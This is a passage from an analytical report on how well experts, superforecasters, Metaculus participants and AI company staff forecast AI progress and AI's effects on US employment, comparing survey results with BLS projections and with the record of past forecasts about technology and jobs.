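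Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number predictions. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. The two combinations thus reduced the error by 39 and 32 percent, though the researchers describe the gains as 65 and 46 percent. Most of the benefit came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their probability distributions. Performance weights cut the remaining error by only about another 12 percent, and they seem to have come from the same questions used to measure the errors, which would exaggerate their benefit.

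One panel shows why averaging the distributions helps. Its 48 members estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their medians up to 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

Cooke co-wrote both validation studies, and other researchers' results are more mixed. Robert Clemen held back one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that holding back one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 percent, and it lands heads five times and tails five times.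 The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the combination gives 50 percent to each side. If the analyst holds back one of the tails, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives tails only 32 percent. Holding back one of the heads lowers the probability of heads in the same way.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all the weight for some choices of questions and none for others. Bolger and Rowe argue that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments, according to *A Comparison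 of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

Adding seed questions helps less if their answers tend to move together, because a single unexpected event can then make every expert score badly. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three social science studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each and estimated that they carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent.

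Good seed questions, which test experts on figures the analyst already knows, are especially hard to write for employment. An analyst could ask about past changes in the number of paralegals, truck drivers or nurses, much as *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts about past food prices before asking about future ones. But a recession or a pandemic affects most occupations together, so questions about 20 occupations in 2020 would reveal little more about an expert's accuracy than a question about one. Seed questions about the past also favor people who know how the labor market used to work, who may not be the people who best understand AI.

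### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments score people on forecasts of future events. The organizers write questions with a deadline and an exact rule for settling them, such as "Will BLS report unemployment of 6 percent or more for any month of 2027?" Participants state probabilities and may revise them as news arrives. After the deadline, the organizers calculate Brier scores or a similar measure of accuracy and average them over many questions. When combining forecasts, they can give more weight to people who have scored well.

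The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team, which picked a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 participants. Forecasts of this kind are often well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million settled questions. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

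AI systems are now about as good as the best people at such questions. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander says it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many forecasts about AI and jobs are conditional, because they assume a certain pace of AI progress.

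### How well people have forecast AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The tournament had four stages, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

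By mid-2025, the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25.0 | 7.2 |
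| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The four results were not independent, because faster AI progress makes all of them more likely. The forecasters' errors are therefore better treated as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

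Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

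However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend will continue". The institute says this was because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs have no reliable trend to use instead.

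Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for forecasts every month. In late 2025 it asked about the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

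That miss looks larger than it was because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, while the four best models before it had each solved one. But other forecasts have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several with what happened. The table adds the panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, from *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel.

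| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | Median expert: 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
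| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd, a panel member who has long argued that AI will advance quickly, chose which forecasts to discuss, and the institute does not seem to have published its own accuracy report on LEAP. But his own forecasts were usually higher than other people's, and his two clear misses were also too low. Some forecasters have instead expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote, described extremely fast AI improvement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of that pace, and later raised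 the figure to about 75 percent.

### What exactly did the panel forecast?

Even a well-run survey can mislead if its results are reported as answers to a different question. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can outcompete any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. But when the institute announced the panel in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out the difference.

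A panelist's own probability of rapid progress can differ considerably from the share of the panel they expect to choose the rapid scenario. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. They expect 80 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or 21.5 percent, more than twice their own probability. Another panelist might see a 30 percent chance of rapid progress but expect shares of only 60 and 2 percent because they think the panel is skeptical. Their expected share is 19.4 percent, lower than the first panelist's, although they think rapid progress is three times as likely. Some panelists probably also gave their own probability because they misread the question.

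The institute had a good reason for its wording: people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, while anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Asking for both numbers would have solved the problem. Because the 23 percent is not a probability, it can't be used to combine the employment forecasts for each scenario into one, which requires the probability of each scenario.

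Leaving out caveats can also change how a result reads. In February 2026, the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' accuracy on a benchmark by 2028, earlier than experts or the public expected. Its blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many superforecasters had explained why an early win would mean little. For example, the benchmark compares new AI systems with people's results from 2024, and testing many systems makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute's full report included the caveats.

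### What this record says about jobs

Nobody has yet scored these groups on a long-range employment forecast. Most of the employment questions concern a date 5 to 25 years away, whereas an AI company can settle a benchmark question by releasing a model. The 2022 tournament included a question on labor force participation in rich countries, which the organizers will settle in 2030. Many forecasts will never be scored, because they are conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and at most one of those conditions will come true.

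Accuracy on short-term questions may not help us choose whom to trust about 2035 either. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the 38 settled questions had much the same views on the long-term risks of human extinction and catastrophe as people who did badly. This evidence isn't about jobs, but it is the closest available.

We also can't assume that people who underestimate AI progress will underestimate job losses. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews 69 settled questions from a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value, though that difference could be due to chance. Most questions closed before or soon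 after ChatGPT came out.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario has AI doing 12 percent of tasks, because it assumes that AI can do 30 percent of tasks and that firms use it for 40 percent of that work. If AI could instead do 50 percent of tasks but firms used it for only 24 percent of that work, the forecast would still be right. If capability and adoption both exceeded the assumptions, the errors would compound. Recent figures suggest compounding, because AI-assisted work and revenue were both higher than forecast.

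Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment by 2026, and so far they have been right about total employment. But a rule that always predicts no change would have given the same forecast, and it would also be accurate until employment changed.

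## What expert panels and forecasters expect for AI and jobs

Several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI's effect on employment. The most detailed come from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

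### How the survey worked

Everyone gave unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they expect to happen, and conditional forecasts, which assume one of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
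- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all paralegals, clerks and freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. Firms may still not use it, so a forecaster could think rapid AI progress is likely but expect little change in employment.

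On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. Each figure is the probability that a panel of experts would later pick that scenario as the best match. Members of LEAP gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026, but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

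Experts spent about eight hours on the questions and earned $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues gave prizes for the best explanations, not for accuracy. They also asked people to reconsider inconsistent answers, such as scenario probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and kept 121, or 2.5 percent. The 69 economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only 35 percent were based in North America. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference to the results, but it cannot correct for a stronger interest in AI among people willing to spend a day on the subject.

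### Participation with and without rapid AI

The table shows each group's median forecast of the labor force participation rate, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| Group | 2030, unconditional (%) | 2030, rapid scenario (%) | 2050, unconditional (%) | 2050, rapid scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 62.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
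| Public | 62.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the decline in labor force participation that the economists expect in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs. They base this on a comparison with the slow scenario. The economists expect participation to fall from 62 percent in early 2026 to 55 percent in 2050 with rapid progress, and to 59.2 percent with slow progress. The difference is 4.2 points, which is 60 percent of the 7-point decline rather than half. With about 270 million adults, that is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. The figure is a number of people missing from the labor force, not a number of jobs.

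How much of the decline is attributed to AI depends on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects labor force participation of about 62 percent in 2050, almost the same as now. If CBO is right about aging and other trends, AI would account for nearly all of a fall to 55 percent. Subtracting the slow scenario's 2.8-point decline also treats all of that decline as unrelated to AI, although AI improves in that scenario too.

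In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues report an 80 percent interval of 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050. They took the medians of the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles, so the interval shows how uncertain a typical economist is. Pooling everyone's probability distributions, which adds the disagreement between people, widened the range to 44.8 to 64.7 percent. The pooled distribution gave about a 14 percent chance of participation below 45 percent. A fall from 62 to 45 percent would remove about 46 million of today's adults from the labor force. Since the economists give the rapid scenario itself a 14 percent chance, that scenario adds about 2 percentage points to the overall chance of such a fall.

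Economists expect most of the decline in employment from AI to come from people leaving the labor force. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is 5 percent unconditionally and 6 percent in the rapid scenario, while AI experts expect 8 percent in that scenario. All three figures are below the 10–20 percent that Amodei predicted for the next few years.

The median economist thought a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points, and that a federal job guarantee would raise it by up to 2 points. Each effect is about as large as the difference in participation between the slow and rapid AI scenarios in 2030. Few respondents expected the government to adopt either policy soon, but many thought rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely.

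### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

People can disagree about AI's effect on jobs because they expect AI to improve at different speeds or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu's small productivity estimate and other economists' forecasts of explosive growth are partly compatible, because the economists apply similar reasoning to very different AI systems.

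Karger and colleagues tested the claim by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's percentiles, pooled the distributions, and divided the spread among four sources. For participation, they obtained:

| Source of the spread | 2030 (%) | 2050 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about participation within a scenario | 85.2 | 56.7 |
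| Disagreement between economists about participation within a scenario | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Economists disagree far more about what would happen within a given scenario than about which scenario will happen. Most of the spread in their forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty, particularly for 2030.

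The economists' medians help explain why the last row is so small. The economists disagree about AI, with a quarter giving the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less and another quarter giving it 20 percent or more. But that scenario lowers participation in 2050 by only about 4 points, so raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent lowers an economist's overall forecast by 0.133 × 4, or about half a point. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts is much larger, at 6.7 points.

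If someone expects rapid AI to lower participation by 30 points, the same change in probability would lower their overall forecast by 4 points. That person's forecast depends heavily on the speed of AI progress, while the forecast of the typical economist in the survey depends on it very little. The survey does not measure how common such views are among people who were not invited or did not reply.

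The 2050 result has a more serious problem. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how it changes over the next twenty years. Two economists can assume the same scenario and disagree about 2050 because one expects AI to stall after 2030 and the other expects it to keep improving. The table counts this as disagreement about the economy, although it is disagreement about AI progress, which is what Cunningham had in mind.

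The 2030 result mostly avoids this problem, but its participation forecast is for the beginning of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of that year. Abilities that arrive during 2030 therefore cannot affect the participation figure.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid scenario has no upper bound, so people may have imagined very different systems, and that each scenario combines office work with robotics. They reply that the written explanations suggest people read the scenarios fairly consistently, and that most who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots. They also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for the unconditional forecast. This probably hides little, since the economists' medians imply that those two scenarios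 differ by less than a point in 2050.

The decomposition is good evidence that economists disagree about how a given AI would affect employment, but weaker evidence that they would still disagree as much if they agreed on how AI would develop through 2050.

### How much history is in the forecasts

Economists expect considerable AI progress but economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, close to the recent rate. They most often explained this growth forecast by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, and cited electrification, cars and personal computers, whose effects on productivity took decades to appear. In their explanations of labor force participation, the most common themes were jobs lost to AI, workers moving and retraining, demographic change, and past participation levels.

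Expert judgment is therefore not independent of historical analogy. A forecaster who averages the economists' forecast with an estimate based on electricity counts the electricity analogy twice. The survey also prominently displayed past data beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues think this may have kept answers too close to the historical record.

They describe even the rapid-scenario forecasts as large shifts with historical parallels, and note that labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s. But participation was low then because far fewer women worked for pay. A fall to 55 percent because employers needed fewer people would have very different effects on household incomes.

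The economists' forecasts for occupations also seem to follow past trends. Each economist ranked 10 of 43 occupation groups by expected change in employment from 2025 to 2030. Most expected growth in personal care and health work, and declines among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their answers had no relationship to the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the ranking hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the blue-collar share of the labor force to fall from 13 to 8 percent by 2050 and the white-collar share to stay near 20 percent. Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to fall to 16 percent and AI experts to 18 percent. A large blue-collar decline makes sense because the scenario includes capable robots, but AI also surpasses people at most cognitive tasks in that scenario, so the economists' stable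 white-collar share is harder to explain.

The economists' assumption of slow adoption already looks doubtful. They expected AI to assist with 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024. Todd put the figure at 5.7 percent by the end of 2025. If the two sources measure the same thing, another two years at that pace would take it past 10 percent by the end of 2027. Slow adoption was the economists' main reason for expecting modest effects, so an error here would matter more than an error about a benchmark. But using AI for part of the day is a much smaller change than reorganizing a firm around it.

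### The Metaculus labor forecasts

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes forecasts that anyone can update at any time. Participants submit a probability distribution for each quantity, such as the percentage change in US employment between 2025 and 2035. They do not stake money. Metaculus scores their forecasts when the answer is known, and they compete for cash prizes, medals and places on accuracy leaderboards. Five professional forecasters, chosen for their records on at least 75 scored questions, also have to explain their reasoning.

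The published figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose five people forecast +2, +1, −3, −5 and −8 percent, and their weights from oldest to newest are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The plain median is −3. The weighted median is −5, because more than half of the total weight is at or below that value. Weighting keeps the forecast current, but it favors people who update their forecasts often, who may react most strongly to news.

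In early December 2026, the median forecast was that total employment would be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. BLS projects that employment will grow 3.5 percent by 2035. The two forecasts for 2035 differ by almost 13 million jobs, based on the BLS count of 170.3 million jobs in 2025.

Comparing these with the survey requires converting the economists' participation and unemployment forecasts into employment. In early 2025, participation was 62.6 percent and unemployment about 4 percent, so 60.1 percent of adults worked. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 are 61 percent participation and 5 percent unemployment, which would put 58.0 percent of adults in work, 3.6 percent below the 2025 share. If the adult population grows 3 percent every five years, total employment falls about 0.7 percent by 2030. The same calculation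 for 2035, assuming participation follows a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts, gives a rise of about 1 percent.

| Change in employment since 2025 (%) | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | +1 | −0.5 | −4 |
| BLS projection, spread evenly over the decade | +0.7 | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| Economists in the survey, converted | n/a | −0.7 | +1 |

Economists whose forecasts seem close to trend therefore agree with Metaculus that employment will not grow by 2030. The conversion is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions and depends on population growth. If the adult population grows 2 percent instead of 3, employment falls 1.6 percent by 2030.

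Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a forecast with little or no AI and attributes most of the gap to AI. That probably overstates AI's share, because BLS assumes full employment in 2035, while Metaculus participants have to allow for a recession that year. Metaculus has also asked what would happen if AI stopped improving or if the economy kept growing, and it plans to publish the comparison. One professional forecaster expects that if AI stagnated, its effects would be broad but shallow, and the labor market could absorb them without losing many jobs.

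The professionals also use precedents. One noted that the number of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half, even though their technology was nearly obsolete. The same forecaster expects new AI-based firms to need several years to displace established ones. Another expects new jobs to limit job losses until 2030, as they did in past technological revolutions, but thinks AI will have improved too much by 2035 for this to continue.

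Metaculus participants also expect the average workweek to be about two hours shorter by 2035. If the workweek is now 38 hours, total hours worked would fall about 9 percent, more than twice the expected percentage drop in the number of workers. Participants expect median wages to rise, but they also expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035.

They expect large declines in employment for lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers, which fits those jobs' high exposure scores. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, who are also highly exposed, because parents and schools want a person in the classroom. They also expect robots to displace many warehouse workers, whose exposure scores are low. In Washington State, they expect health care employment to keep growing through 2027.

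Metaculus also charts the average forecast for its three most vulnerable occupation groups and its three least vulnerable. It picks the groups by their forecasts for 2035, so some of them were probably selected because participants misjudged them. The gap between the two lines is therefore likely to be larger than the eventual difference.

### AI company staff, the public and employers

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic staff and US adults expect from AI. The researchers and one of the two groups they compared come from Anthropic, which sells AI. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of US adults say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

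Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in each group. This supports Cunningham, because the two groups seem to share a view of how AI affects jobs but expect AI to have different abilities. It does not contradict the survey of economists, since economists may disagree with each other about the economy while AI company staff and the public disagree mainly about AI. But the similar link is limited evidence of a shared view, because pessimistic people may give gloomy answers to both questions.

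According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 through an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. The staff poll had no such option.

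The researchers also put each person's answers into the model that Korinek and colleagues built for their scenarios. The median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 percent using US adults' answers and 17.1 percent using staff answers. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap.

Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast average annual growth from 2025 to 2029 directly, and the median forecast was 2.4 percent. The samples and dates differ, but the method is probably the main reason for the gap. People who forecast growth directly can look at past growth and allow for delays they cannot name, whereas when people estimate how much work AI will do, the effect on the economy, including any delay, is calculated with a model. A method that starts from AI's abilities is therefore likely to give larger effects, whoever answers the questions.

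The public's fears also differ from its forecasts. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64 percent of nearly 52,000 Americans surveyed in late 2025 feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. Yet in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public expected a smaller fall in participation by 2050 than economists did. The two results are compatible because people can fear an outcome they consider unlikely.

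Employers are more optimistic about the number of jobs. Sina's *世界经济论坛称，未来五年AI将重塑数百万个工作岗位* (2026) describes a World Economic Forum report of December 3, in which employers expect 217 million jobs to be created and 128 million to be lost worldwide by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. These totals appear to cover all causes, not only AI. Employers know their own hiring plans better than economists do, but they cannot report the plans of firms that do not exist yet, and few would predict that a competitor will put them out of business. Population growth alone could also produce a net gain.

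### When the forecasts can be scored

The Metaculus forecast for 2027 can be checked first, but it is so close to the BLS projection spread evenly over its years that the result will not favor either. The first useful comparison will be in 2030, when employment about 2 percent above its 2025 level would favor BLS and employment slightly below that level would favor Metaculus and the economists. A recession could produce the lower number even if AI had no effect, so a fair test would also check whether occupations exposed to AI had lost more jobs than others.

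The labor force participation rate at the start of 2030 will reveal little about which group in the survey forecast better. The unconditional median forecast is 61 percent for economists and 62 percent for superforecasters, but the pooled economists' forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. If both groups' forecasts followed a bell curve with that spread, a result of exactly 62 percent would be about 3 percent more likely under the superforecasters' forecast than under the economists'. A result below 59 percent would count against both medians, though each group gave such outcomes a substantial probability.

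At the end of 2030, experts can judge which AI scenario came closest to what happened. If AI progress is rapid, labor force participation that year will not show whether economists or superforecasters forecast better, because their medians differ by 0.1 percentage points. Economists expect rapid progress to lower participation to about 55 percent by 2050, which can't be checked until then.

Economic growth in 2030 is a much clearer test of Anthropic staff's expectations. Growth near 3 percent would fit the economists' forecasts and would be very hard to reconcile with the 17.1 percent implied by the staff's answers. But it would not show whether the staff had overestimated AI or the model had produced too high a growth figure from reasonable expectations.

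Forecasts for individual occupations may be the first that can be clearly tested, because BLS publishes new counts every year. Metaculus settles its occupation questions with these counts, converted to the 2025 classification if BLS changes its categories. BLS warns against using the counts to measure trends, so small changes will mean little. But the forecasts for software developers are far apart, since BLS projected rapid growth and Metaculus participants expect a large decline by 2035. If the number of developers is still rising in 2030, that would favor the BLS projection.

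## How past forecasts of technology and jobs turned out

It is too early to score current forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, but many older forecasts about machines and jobs have passed their target dates. Some relied on judgment, collected through committees and surveys of experts and employers. The economist Alan Blinder, and later Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, rated occupations by the tasks they involve. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modeled the whole US economy, and the labor economists Allan and Timothy Hunt studied a single machine, the industrial robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) mostly extends past trends, so its projections are a useful benchmark.

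| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert judgment** | | | | |
| 1964 | "Triple Revolution" memorandum | Machines will need ever less human labor | None given | US unemployment fell from about 5 to 3.5 percent by 1969 |
| 2014 | Pew Research Center canvass | 48 percent of experts expect AI and robots to displace more jobs than they create | 2025 | US employment rose about 13 percent from 2014 to 2024 |
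| 2014 | Gartner | Software and robots will take a third of jobs | 2025 | As above |
| 2016 | World Economic Forum | Net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2020 | The pandemic hid any effect |
| 2020 | World Economic Forum | 85 million jobs displaced, 97 million created | 2025 | Nobody counts either number |
| **Task-by-task ratings** | | | | |
| 2007 | Blinder | 22–29 percent of US jobs could move abroad | 10–20 years | No link between ratings and job growth after a decade |
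| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation | 10–20 years | Total employment grew |
| **Models and studies of one technology** | | | | |
| 1983 | Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 US robots, 100,000–200,000 jobs lost | 1990 | About 40,000 robots |
| 1984 | Leontief and Duchin | The same output will need 20 million fewer workers | 2000 | Employment rose by about 37 million from 1980 |
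| **Trend extrapolation** | | | | |
| 2007 | BLS | 166.2 million US jobs | 2016 | 161.0 million even in 2018 |
| 2009 | BLS | Jobs up 10.1 percent from 2008 | 2018 | Up 6.6 percent |
| 2015 | BLS | Jobs up 6.5 percent from 2014 | 2024 | Up 12.9 percent |

### Committees, canvasses and employer surveys

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost without limit while using less and less labor, and they asked for a guaranteed income. They blamed unemployment on machines gaining abilities faster than many people could keep up (quoted in an opinion article in The Washington Times, 2026).

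The memorandum gave no date or number for future job losses, so its forecast could be defended as early rather than wrong. But its explanation for the unemployment of 1964 can be checked. Michael Handel's 2022 article for BLS reports that unemployment fell to 3.5 percent when growth picked up later in the decade. Computers kept spreading during that time. In 1966, a presidential commission that few people now remember correctly blamed weak demand for the 1964 unemployment.

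In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 1,900 invited experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. No statistical agency counts the jobs a technology creates or destroys, so the question has no exact answer. But total US employment grew from about 151 million in 2014 to 170.0 million in 2024 (the 2024 figure is from *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, 2026), so the 52 percent were probably right. Because the experts were split almost evenly, though, they gave no clear forecast as a group.

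In 2014, Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the technology research firm Gartner, said that software, robots and smart machines would take one in three jobs by 2025. A third of US jobs that year was about 50 million. If that many had disappeared, employers would have had to create almost 70 million others by 2025 to reach the actual total, and the mix of occupations would have changed far more than it did.

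The World Economic Forum asks large employers how they expect their workforces to change. In 2016 it forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs by 2020. In 2018 it forecast 133 million new roles and 75 million displaced ones by 2022, a net gain of 58 million. In 2020 it forecast a net gain of 12 million by 2025. Employers' plans are unlikely to have changed that much in under five years. The Forum changed which countries it covered and how it scaled up the answers, and those choices can evidently change the result by tens of millions of jobs.

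The 2016 survey also shows how a forecast can come true by accident. Employers predicted a loss of jobs, and the government's household survey found that the number of Americans with jobs fell from 148.8 million in 2015 to 147.8 million in 2020. But employment had risen to 157.5 million in 2019, before the pandemic caused the fall.

### Ratings of which jobs could go

Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could already be moved abroad or would become movable within a decade or two, an estimate he first released in 2007. He scored each occupation from 0 to 100, based on whether its work had to be done in a particular place and whether quality would suffer at a distance, and added up the jobs in high-scoring occupations. Later studies of AI used much the same method, although offshoring is different from automation.

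In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) used census data to compare the offshorability scores of 414 occupations with their job growth over the following decade and found no relationship. According to newspaper coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable added jobs and 11 lost them. The 26 together had a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs, while his next tier gained more than 1.5 million.

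The share of people working from home did rise most in the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to move abroad. He seems to have correctly identified which work people could do remotely, but employers mostly gave it to Americans. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, which runs a website for hiring remote freelancers and benefits from that conclusion.

An average over 414 occupations can also hide large effects in a few of them. Computer programming is an obvious candidate for offshoring, and the number of US programmers fell 41 percent from 2008 to 2018. BLS expected a further decline, mostly because of offshoring.

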